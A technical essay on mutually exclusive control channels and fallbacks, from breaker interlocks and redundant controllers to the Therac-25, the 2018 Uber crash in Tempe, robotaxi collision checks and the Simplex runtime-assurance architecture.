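# Mutually exclusive control channels and fallback mechanisms in AI systems

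## Exclusive control and the interlocks that enforce it

A control channel is a route by which commands reach a machine's actuators (the parts that move or switch something, such as motors, brakes, valves and switches) or by which changes reach a stored record. Many automated systems have two. The primary channel gives commands in ordinary operation, and in newer systems it is often a model trained on data. The fallback channel takes over when the primary channel fails or meets conditions it can't handle. It may be a simpler program, a second computer, a factory-fitted safety system or a person. Two channels are mutually exclusive when at most one of them can command a given actuator or change a given record at any moment.

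Exclusive control prevents conflicting orders, such as a computer steering left while a person steers right. But a fallback that cannot act while the primary channel is in command also cannot act when the primary channel has failed and nothing has detected the failure. Most techniques for managing this trade-off are older than AI. Railway and electrical engineers developed them for track switches and power supplies, and designers of driverless cars, robots and software agents now use similar ones. Much of the best evidence on how these techniques fail also comes from conventional automation and applies only indirectly to learned controllers.

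### The two errors

At any moment each channel either commands or does not, which gives four possible states.

| Primary channel commands | Fallback channel commands | State |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Normal operation |
| No | Yes | Fallback in command |
| Yes | Yes | Error: both in command |
| No | No | Error: neither in command (harmless only if the machine is already in a safe state, such as parked) |

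An interlock is a mechanical, electrical or software arrangement that makes one action impossible while another condition holds. An interlock between two channels prevents both from being active at once, but it still allows neither to be active. A machine that must keep working needs exactly one active channel, so something else has to make sure that one is active. This may be an arbiter (the component that decides which channel's commands take effect), a timer, or an operator who remembers to close the second switch after opening the first.

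Both errors occur in current equipment. The German manufacturer Siemens sells pairs of industrial controllers that run as primary and backup and synchronize over cables. Siemens' *Application planning* describes a failure in which broken cables leave the former backup running as a second primary. Each controller then operates as if it were alone, and the state of the whole system is "undefined". The opposite error is easy to overlook in a car. The documentation for Autoware, an open-source software project for driverless vehicles, warns that a vehicle does not stop just because it ignores the software's commands. It keeps moving according to the manual controls, which may not be in a sensible state if the driver's seat is empty.

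Whether it is worse to have both channels active or neither depends on the machine. A house with a backup generator loses power if it is connected to neither the generator nor the grid, but connecting it to both can send current into the grid and kill someone working on the lines. For an aircraft in flight, having no active channel may well be worse than having two.

### What the fallback does while it waits

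A fallback channel may be kept off until it is needed. A portable generator in a garage cannot interfere with the mains, but it takes time to start, and the owner can find out whether it will start only by trying it.

A fallback may also run without authority over the machine. It receives the same sensor readings as the primary channel and calculates its own commands, but these have no effect on the machine, even if they indicate danger, until the switchover, when control passes from the primary to the fallback. Reliability engineers call this a hot standby. It can take over quickly, and comparing its output with the primary's gives some chance of detecting a fault.

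A fallback may be allowed to intervene at any time, like an emergency brake that works regardless of who is driving. It can act even if nothing else has detected that the primary channel has failed, but it can also intervene when nothing is wrong.

A standby channel that is not allowed to intervene can look identical from outside to one that is, since both are powered, connected and calculating. The difference may be a single wire or one line in a configuration file.

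### Interlocks, from steel plates to software

The entry *interlocking device* (1984) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets electrical standards, covers any device that makes the operation of one switch depend on the position or operation of other equipment. A narrower entry, *type of interlock*, describes two mechanisms whose states exclude each other so that two power sources can never be connected to each other.

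The simplest interlock is a sliding plate. Mains power enters a house through a main breaker, and a portable generator can feed the same panel through a second one. If both breakers are closed, the generator pushes current out into the street's lines. CDC's *Worker Safety in a Power Outage* warns that this can injure or kill repair workers. The plate sits on the panel cover between the two breaker handles and blocks the generator's handle while the main breaker is on. To change over, the owner switches the main breaker off, slides the plate into the space its handle has left, and switches the generator breaker on. The plate now blocks the main breaker. This arrangement has no sensor or program to go wrong, but it has two weaknesses. Anyone who removes the panel cover may remove the interlock with it. Isolating a channel also tends to hide its condition as well as its commands. While the main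 breaker is off, nothing in the house shows that mains power has returned, unless the owner switches back to try or fits a separate alarm.

Trapped keys do the same job for equipment that stands far apart. The French inventor Paul Bouré devised locks of this family in 1893 for railway safety. In an electric kiln, one key fits both the power switch and the door. While the power is on, the switch holds the key fast. Turning the power off releases the key, and a plunger then stops anyone from turning the power on again. The key opens the door, and the door's lock holds it until the door is shut. Power and open door exclude each other because a single key cannot be in two places, so a careless duplicate defeats the whole scheme. (The lease, a time-limited permission to change a shared record, is a software relative of the trapped key.)

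Three-phase motors that must run in both directions use electrical interlocks. Two contactors, heavy switches that close when current flows through a coil, connect the motor to the supply. The forward contactor connects the three phases in order and the reverse contactor swaps two of them, so closing both short-circuits the supply. In the article *Reversing Motor Contactors*, Miskiewicz, an employee of a contactor supplier, recommends two layers of protection. The first is a bar that physically stops either contactor from closing while the other is closed. The second is a small auxiliary contact on each contactor, which opens when that contactor closes. The designer wires each auxiliary contact into the circuit that feeds the other contactor's coil, so energising one coil cuts the path to the other.

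Most of the failures that Miskiewicz describes happen because the interlock does not cover every control path. A hoist works from its local buttons but trips its protection from a remote station, because someone connected the remote switch on the coil side of the interlock contact, bypassing the interlock. A packaging machine is interlocked only in automatic mode, which technicians discover when they set it up by hand. To prevent such failures, every path that can energise a coil must pass through the interlock, and the same rule applies directly to software. A mechanical bar still protects a miswired circuit, as *Using 2NO/2NC Contacts to Make Motor Starters More Fail‑Safe* points out, but it does not help against a contact that has welded shut.

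The same article recommends a spare contact that confirms that a contactor has really opened, because it can fail to open when commanded. High-voltage switchgear can use two position signals for each switch. In the logic in ABB's *Application manual*, a reading is valid only when exactly one of them is high. The logic allows both to be low while the switch moves, which can take up to ten seconds for some types. If they stay low, or as soon as both are high, it treats the position as unknown, alerts the operator and blocks operation.

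The software equivalent of the sliding plate is a mode variable, a stored value that every program checks before it acts. Autoware defines one for the vehicle. In autonomous mode the vehicle accepts all of the software's commands, including those for speed and steering, and in manual mode it ignores them all. Two intermediate modes give the software only the steering or only the speed. A person and a computer can then drive at the same time without breaking exclusivity, because exclusivity applies to each actuator separately. The definition does not settle which commands a vehicle accepts in three further modes, labelled disengaged, no command and not ready. Unlike a steel plate, which physically blocks a handle, a mode variable works only if every program that reads it interprets it in the same way.

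Changes to the variable are also restricted. Under Autoware's rules, the vehicle rejects a request for a new mode if the change would be unsafe, for example during a hardware fault or an emergency stop, or when the old and new commands differ widely, which could make the vehicle lurch. But requests to switch to manual driving go through the same interface, so the vehicle could reject one that someone makes because of a hardware fault.

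Priority logic avoids some of this difficulty. An arbiter receives commands from several sources and passes on those from the highest-ranking one. TIER IV's *Vehicle Cmd Gate*, an older design from a Japanese driverless-car company, selects either the planned trajectory or a remote operator's commands, and stops the vehicle urgently if it receives an emergency command. In a newer Autoware design, the arbiter has a built-in source that generates a stop command, so it can still stop the vehicle if all outside sources stop sending commands.

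With priority logic, control can be exclusive without shutting out the fallback. Only one set of commands reaches the wheels at a time, but the emergency source can displace the others at any moment. Both channels now depend on the same arbiter, so it must work.

The standard warning against leaving such protection entirely to software is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine of the 1980s with conventional code and no learned component. It had an electron mode, with a weak beam that magnets spread out, and an X-ray mode, with a beam current about a hundred times greater that had to pass through a target and a filter before reaching the patient. The strong beam must never be used without the filter. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the manufacturer replaced many such devices with software checks on the Therac-25, as Leveson and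 Turner recount in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Setting the magnets took about eight seconds. If an operator changed the mode or energy on the screen and finished within that time, one part of the program acted on the new entry while another kept the old settings, and no check compared them. The machine gave six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, several of them fatal, and investigators traced two, in Tyler, Texas, to this bug. The Therac-20 had the same bug, but its protective circuits kept the beam off. A physicist in Chicago found the bug there because fuses blew whenever new students made unusual edits. The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a circuit that halts the beam after a single excessive pulse, which Leveson and Turner describe as in effect a hardware interlock. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson found that designers of medical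 devices, aircraft and weapons still often replaced hardware interlocks with software.

### The order of a switchover

Break-before-make switching disconnects the old channel before connecting the new one, which leaves a period when neither is in control. Make-before-break switching avoids this gap by connecting the new channel first, but both channels are in control during the overlap. In a building's electrical system, break-before-make transfer interrupts power for a few milliseconds to several seconds or more, according to a paper by the US military's Tri-Service Electrical Working Group (2008).

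NIH's *Closed Transition Automatic Transfer Switch* (2016), a bulletin for managers of research buildings, sets out the strict conditions under which make-before-break avoids the gap. The switch first checks that the two supplies' voltages, frequencies and phases agree within set limits. Utilities normally allow an overlap of at most 100 milliseconds, or six cycles of American mains current. Even well-matched supplies differ slightly, so current surges between them when they connect, and the breakers must be able to carry it. A timer that nobody can disable should separate the supplies if the overlap lasts too long.

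According to the NIH bulletin, the switch reverts to break-before-make if the normal supply has failed. An overlap needs two working sources, so it can be used for tests and for the planned return to mains power, but not in the emergency that the generator is there for. Control channels have the same limitation. A driver can take over gradually from a computer that is working well, but when the computer has crashed there is nothing to overlap with, so the designer has to decide in advance what the machine does in the gap before the driver takes over.

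### A standby that may not take over yet

Factories that must run without interruption often use two programmable controllers, the computers that operate valves and motors. These conventional automation systems show in unusual detail what a standby needs before it can take over. In Rockwell Automation's *Logix Designer Application Capabilities and Redundancy State*, the secondary controller always has a named state. A "synchronized" secondary can take control with minimal disturbance. A "synchronizing" secondary is still catching up and cannot become the primary. A "disqualified" secondary cannot take control if the primary fails. Secondaries in the last two states are deliberately kept from taking control, because a controller with out-of-date values might reopen a valve that the primary had just closed.

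Rockwell Automation's *Qualification and Synchronization* describes how a redundant pair becomes synchronized. The system first verifies that both racks hold the right modules and firmware and can communicate. It then copies all current variable values, any values engineers have forced by hand, recent program edits and the fault record to the backup. According to Siemens' *S7-1500R/H redundant system* (2022), a Siemens backup joins redundant operation only after synchronization succeeds. On Rockwell controllers that also run a safety program, the system briefly mutes the safety function during qualification, which can reduce protection. If the muting lasts too long, the primary resumes the safety function alone.

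Once the pair is ready, a switchover can take as little as 20 milliseconds, although Rockwell Automation's *Controller Switchovers* notes that operators' screens may lose contact for up to 30 seconds. The two controllers' key switches should be in the same position. If the primary's is set to "run" and the secondary's to "program", the secondary takes over in program mode, in which it does not execute the control program.

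The triggers for a switchover are loss of power, a major fault, a failed or removed module, certain lost connections, and an explicit command from the program or an engineer. All but the last are faults that electronics can detect in themselves. Bad commands from a primary controller that is otherwise running perfectly are not a trigger, and switching would help little because the secondary holds the same program and data.

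### Failing towards a safe state

Interlocks and arbiters can themselves lose power or break. Fail-safe design ensures that the most likely failures leave the machine in a harmless state. Air pressure holds a truck's parking brakes off against springs, so a serious leak applies them. A railway semaphore arm returns to "danger" if its cable snaps. Factory alarm circuits carry current when all is well, so a cut wire raises the alarm. Each system needs continuous force or current to stay out of its safe state. Control software can apply the same idea with a heartbeat, a recurring signal whose absence counts as a failure. Autoware lists a heartbeat among the inputs to its command gate. Traffic lights add a separate monitor against the "both" error, which sets every lamp flashing if the controller shows green in conflicting directions.

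All of this assumes that the machine can reach a safe state without help. Switching off a lathe makes it safe, but switching off an aircraft's flight controls does not. Even when a safe state exists, people can disagree about what it is. A door that unlocks in a power cut lets people escape a fire but also lets burglars in. Siemens' *System overview* distinguishes fail-safe systems, which protect people by shutting down, from fault-tolerant systems, which protect production by continuing to run. A duplicated controller in a fault-tolerant system is a safety measure only when stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

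### Two illustrative calculations

The figures below are illustrations and describe no real machine.

Suppose that the primary channel fails with probability *p* each time a situation demands correct action. Detection coverage, *c*, is the share of those failures that someone or something detects in time for the fallback to act. Once it has command, the fallback fails with probability *q*. An exclusive fallback leaves two routes to harm. Either nothing detects the failure, with probability *p*(1 − *c*), or the system detects it and the fallback fails as well, with probability *pcq*. The total risk is

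*p*[(1 − *c*) + *cq*].

With *p* = 0.001, *c* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.01, the risk is 0.000109, or about 11 in 100,000. Undetected failures account for 10 of the 11, so even a perfect fallback would hardly reduce the risk. A fallback that may always intervene does not depend on detection, and its risk is *pq*, or 1 in 100,000.

That elevenfold advantage leaves out the harm from conflicting commands and unnecessary interventions, and it disappears if such harm occurs more than about once in 10,000 demands. The comparison also assumes that *q* includes the fallback's failures to recognise danger, and a simple emergency brake might miss danger much more than 1% of the time.

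Coverage can be lower than 0.9 in practice. *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, Wu's NASA-supported analysis of aircraft flight controls, defines coverage slightly more broadly, as the probability that the system recovers given that a fault occurs. Its values, drawn from test data, are 0.992 for a majority vote among four computers, 0.89 for a comparison between two, and 0.75 for one computer monitoring itself. In the formula above, a coverage of 0.75 gives a risk of about 26 in 100,000, and 0.992 gives about 2 in 100,000. Wu also found that cutting one group of computers from four to three slightly improved reliability. In the same analysis, the chance of system failure is roughly the number of units, times each unit's chance of failing, times the share of first failures that the system does not handle. A fourth computer adds one more unit that can fail, and the small gain in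 coverage does not make up for it. Arnold (1973), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, had already shown that even a few faults that can each bring down a duplicated system can badly degrade its reliability.

The second illustration is common-cause failure, in which one event disables channels that the designer had counted as independent. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply or the same programming mistake. Engineers call this share the beta factor. The shared causes contribute 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 to the probability that both fail, and coincidental failures add (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, roughly 51 times the probability for independent channels. If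 each channel failed a tenth as often, this pair would fail together about a tenth as often, whereas an independent pair would fail together a hundredth as often.

The 5% assumed in the illustration may be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed beta factors of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and transmitters, where an industry handbook had given 5% to 7%. At 12%, the pair in the illustration would fail about 121 times as often as an independent pair. These figures don't cover learned controllers, and they varied widely between installations, some of which had no shared-cause failures for certain equipment.

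Shared causes also change the first calculation. If 5% of the primary channel's failures also disable the fallback, *q* rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. The risk is then about 15 in 100,000 for the exclusive fallback and 6 in 100,000 for the one that may always intervene, so the latter's advantage falls from elevenfold to less than threefold.

This kind of arithmetic is useful for finding the dominant term, but much less useful for predicting accidents. Leveson reports that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, a calculated probability had helped convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. In its safety analysis of the Therac-25, the manufacturer put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

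## The Uber test car whose emergency braking was switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this braking was off that evening because engaging Uber's system automatically deactivated it.

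The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. The contributing factors include Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The investigators found separately that deactivating Volvo's emergency braking had increased the risks of testing on public roads, but they did not include it in the probable cause.

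### One switch for two systems

To start Uber's system, the operator pulled up a red knob on the centre console and pressed a silver button behind it. All of Volvo's driver assistance was active in manual driving and off in autonomous mode, although the airbags and seat-belt tensioners still worked. Volvo had given Uber the access it needed to make this change automatic. The interlock did what its designers intended, which was to prevent Volvo's braking and Uber's from ever commanding the car at the same time.

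NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, records two reasons that Uber and Volvo gave for not running the two systems at the same time. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The module that controls the brakes also had no rule for prioritizing simultaneous braking commands from both systems. By disabling one system, the companies avoided the need for an arbiter between them.

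The missing priority rule doesn't explain why Uber also switched off the forward collision warning in Volvo's package, which alerts the driver and sends no command to the brakes. Only the radar problem prevented Uber from keeping it.

Volvo's assistance came back on when the car returned to manual driving, which happened as soon as the operator braked, steered, accelerated or pushed the knob down. If Uber's system misjudged an emergency, Volvo's emergency braking could therefore come back on only after the operator had noticed the danger and acted.

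Uber's own emergency braking did not fully replace Volvo's. Police calculated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object). Uber's system could brake at no more than 0.71 g, or 7 m/s², and could increase the deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second. It also did not use that braking in every emergency. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so deactivating Volvo's version did not violate any federal standard.

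### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit of 45, when its radar first detected the pedestrian, who was about 350 feet ahead and crossing from the left. The table shows what the system recorded from that moment.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
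| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
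| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was going to turn right at the next junction, not because of her.

Wrong classifications are normal in an experimental system. These were harmful mainly because the system was programmed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. The pedestrian had been moving steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds, but the system kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement. It also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber's operators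 said they routinely met people crossing this way, and their training covered it.

The system never reported a sensor or system failure, so a standby that takes over when the main controller reports a fault, as in a pair of factory controllers, would have stayed idle.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation needing harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. The system then began what Uber called action suppression. For one second, or until the operator took over, it held back the planned braking while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

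After that second, if braking within the limits would prevent the collision, the system braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, but did not brake as hard as it could to make the crash less severe. The NTSB concluded that this aspect of the design had increased the risks of testing.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. The system could increase deceleration by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, but the emergency began 1.2 seconds before impact. If deceleration could also have risen four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

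### The person as the only fallback

With Volvo's braking off and Uber's held back, the operator was the only fallback channel left. Uber instructed her to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake pedal. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet. This change let Uber run more cars.

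The operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

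According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and hard braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of her. The street lighting was good enough for a driver to see her.

The alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, so it gave the operator almost no help. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later, though that was a routine handover and doesn't show how quickly she would react in an emergency. Detecting the hazard in time therefore depended on whether she happened to be watching.

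The NTSB reviewed research from air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial monitoring, which found that people supervise automation poorly and miss more of its failures when failures are rare. A human fallback can therefore become weaker as the primary channel improves. Uber had cameras facing its operators and could have used them to check for inattention, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Even so, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

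### What Volvo's braking might have done

Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded. Engineers used the car's known position and speed, and varied the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle to create 20 versions of her path. In each one the system detected her at 50 metres. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, and emergency braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because slowing gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

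The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo was also testing its own product. The results are hard to reconcile with the system's stated limits. The system could respond to pedestrians at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking would have begun. The system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph, which would leave it going about 15 mph, rather than the simulated speed of under 10 mph.

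Two sets of physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the Uber car's speed in Tempe towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The European New Car Assessment Programme tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, and it avoided a crossing adult at speeds of up to 37 mph.

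The simulation and the tests both concerned a Volvo without Uber's equipment, with no second set of radars transmitting on the same frequencies and no second source of braking commands. They are good evidence that working emergency braking would have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. They are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Uber had left Volvo's system on in March 2018 and changed nothing else. They also don't show how often Volvo's system would have braked unnecessarily during Uber's ordinary test driving.

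### Alternatives to switching it off

The conflict that Uber and Volvo described was real. A radar that picks up another radar's signals may report objects that do not exist or miss some that do, and a brake module with no priority rule might respond unpredictably to two commands. After the crash, Uber solved both problems while keeping the two systems running. It moved its own radars to a different frequency so they no longer interfered with Volvo's. It also worked with Volvo on a rule that gives priority to one system or the other, depending on the circumstances, when both call for emergency braking.

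Braking is a fairly easy case for such a rule because two braking commands differ only in strength, whereas two steering commands can point in opposite directions. An arbiter could pass on the stronger braking command, but the car would then brake for the false alarms of both systems. Hard braking could also spoil a manoeuvre that the other system has already begun. Uber's system, for example, made a plan 1.5 seconds before the impact to steer around the pedestrian. These problems are a reason to design the rule carefully, but they don't require a car to drive without the second system.

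Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, with Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking active in both driving modes. So the companies found an alternative to making the two systems mutually exclusive within about nine months, while also rebuilding much else. Uber could have postponed its road tests until that work was done, or started sooner and reduced the risk in other ways, such as keeping the second operator or testing at lower speeds, both of which it did later.

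Uber's other technical changes were to the primary channel. It shortened the action suppression delay and later removed it. It allowed the system to brake hard even when this would only make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how fast deceleration could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians who cross between junctions. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber already knew the details of this crash, so the simulation does not show how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

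Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Needless hard braking is more dangerous at 45 mph in traffic, the conditions Uber had originally worried about. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that restoring Volvo's systems had reduced the risks of testing.

### Independent collision checks in current robotaxis

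Two robotaxi companies now describe a second channel that can brake the car while the main system is driving. In the safety case framework that Zoox (2026) published in August, the company describes an extra layer that checks the trajectories its main system plans. The layer uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether a trajectory is safe, and it can intervene if not. Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles, lists independent collision avoidance systems among its backups. They monitor the road ahead of and behind the car for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and can slow or stop the car if the primary system does not respond. (Waymo's cars also carry a second computer that can stop them if the main one fails.)

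Unlike Volvo's in Tempe, neither fallback needs a person to switch it on. Each car still needs a rule for which system takes priority, and neither company spells one out. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) describes a Zoox checker that can veto the main system's trajectory, which would give the checker priority. But a veto doesn't determine what the car should do instead, for example when braking is dangerous because a vehicle is close behind.

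Zoox had been working on the idea for years. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation*, a patent application by King, Packer and colleagues (2022), describes a secondary system that validates the operation of the primary one and can control the vehicle to avoid collisions. In the current design, as described in Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026), the collision avoidance system runs in parallel with the main AI. Its perception software combines deep learning with geometric algorithms that people can interpret, and works on raw data from the vehicle's sensor suite. If the main system relies on the same sensors, as this wording suggests, a dirty or dazzled sensor could mislead both systems even though their algorithms differ, which would be a common-cause failure.

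Most of the evidence that these systems work comes from the companies that build them. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that Zoox's framework rests on the company's own method and assumptions and is not an independent certification. Neither Zoox's framework nor Waymo's description includes figures for how often the independent checks have intervened or how often they were wrong. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare the crashes that the checks prevent with those that needless braking causes.

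Uber's fear of false alarms had some basis, because needless braking can cause crashes. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles within five days. According to the chronology Zoox gave NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, its software had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the vehicle in Las Vegas and had wrongly anticipated a collision in San Francisco. Zoox did not specify in the chronology whether the main system or a separate collision check applied the brakes. NHTSA eventually counted four collisions to which the vehicles had contributed, three of them with injuries. Zoox updated the software and filed a recall in March 2025, though it had told NHTSA that it saw no unreasonable risk.

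Zoox has also had the opposite problem. In April 2025 an empty robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, at speeds above 40 mph the vehicle could make an "inaccurately confident" prediction of another vehicle's behaviour and then be unable to avoid a collision. An independent check helps here only if it predicts the other vehicle's movement better than the main system, and early enough to brake.

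A collision check that looks for obstacles in the planned path may find the path clear even when the car is heading into another danger, such as a fire. The Next Web reported that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis in July 2026 after one failed to detect thick smoke in Las Vegas and drove into the scene of a fire.

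## The Simplex architecture: a learned controller with a verified backup

In the Simplex architecture, a separate program tracks the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, and switches control to a backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. The switch does not depend on the main controller reporting a fault, which Uber's system in Tempe never did.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues had developed the design at Carnegie Mellon University by 1998, for conventional software. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) explain in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* that it was meant to let engineers change a control program safely while the machine was running. Sha published a more general version in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of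 one and the features of the other. Neural networks suit the role of providing features, since nobody can yet prove how a large one will behave in every situation. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the layer that keeps vehicles and robots safe in operation when they use large language and vision models.

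### Two controllers and a decision module

A Simplex system has a primary controller that performs well but is unverified, and a backup simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. A decision module passes one controller's commands to the actuators and blocks the other's, so only one controls the system at a time.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting method but can't verify a fast one. They allow the fast method only to reorder the items, and they set a timer. If the fast method finishes in time, a quick check tests whether the list is in order. If it is late or fails the check, the slow method sorts the list. The final list is therefore always correctly sorted, even if the fast method has errors.

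Nobody can check a steering command in this way, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with, so Sha uses a weaker test. The decision module rejects any command that might take the machine outside the range in which the backup can stabilise it, and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". A learned controller can therefore take wrong turns and waste fuel without triggering a switch to the backup.

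Engineers have to verify everything around the primary controller, but not the controller itself. Sha lists three properties: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, both always run on time, and the backup works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which uses conventional flight software. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

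### The recoverable region and the switching rule

A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit. A car travelling at 10 m/s and 5 m from a wall is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but ordinary brakes can't stop it in time. The recoverable region is the smaller set of states from which the backup can take over and keep the machine admissible from then on. If the backup decelerates the car at a rate *b*, a car at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so its state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away.

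The decision module must switch to the backup before the system reaches the edge of this region, because it checks only at intervals and the primary controller can do harm in between. At each check, the module must account for every state the primary could produce before the next check. The primary keeps command for another interval only if all of those states are recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

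This rule keeps the machine safe indefinitely, provided that it starts in a recoverable state. The primary keeps command only when the check has established that the next state will be recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over in the present state, which is still recoverable, and can keep the machine safe from there. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same test as checking whether the machine would stay safe if the primary ran for one interval and the backup ran thereafter.

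For the car, let *T* be the time between decisions and *a* the hardest acceleration that the primary can command. The primary may keep command only if the distance to the wall is at least

*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. Before the next decision it could travel 2.06 m and reach 10.6 m/s, from which it needs another 11.24 m to stop. It must therefore switch to the backup controller when it has 13.3 m left to stop. The table shows how this distance changes with the assumptions.

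| Assumption | Distance at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| The backup starts braking immediately, with no wait for a decision | 10.0 m |
| The primary holds its speed until the next decision | 12.0 m |
| The primary accelerates until the next decision | 13.3 m |
| As above, then a gap of 0.3 s in which the car coasts | 16.5 m |
| As above, but the car keeps accelerating during the gap | 18.6 m |
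| No gap, but the brakes achieve only 3 m/s² | 20.8 m |

The 0.3-second gap from break-before-make switching adds almost as much distance as the worst misbehaviour possible from the primary controller between decisions. If the actuators hold their last command during the gap, it adds considerably more.

Designers choose different margins. The decision module can test the command the primary has issued, which would let a car holding its speed approach to 12 m. It can also assume the worst possible command, which is safer if the primary might change its command between checks. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, switches when the machine could leave the safe region within two decision periods. In the example, looking two periods ahead would raise the switching distance from 13.3 m to 16.8 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common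 shortcut, which shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one time step and switches whenever the machine is outside the smaller region.

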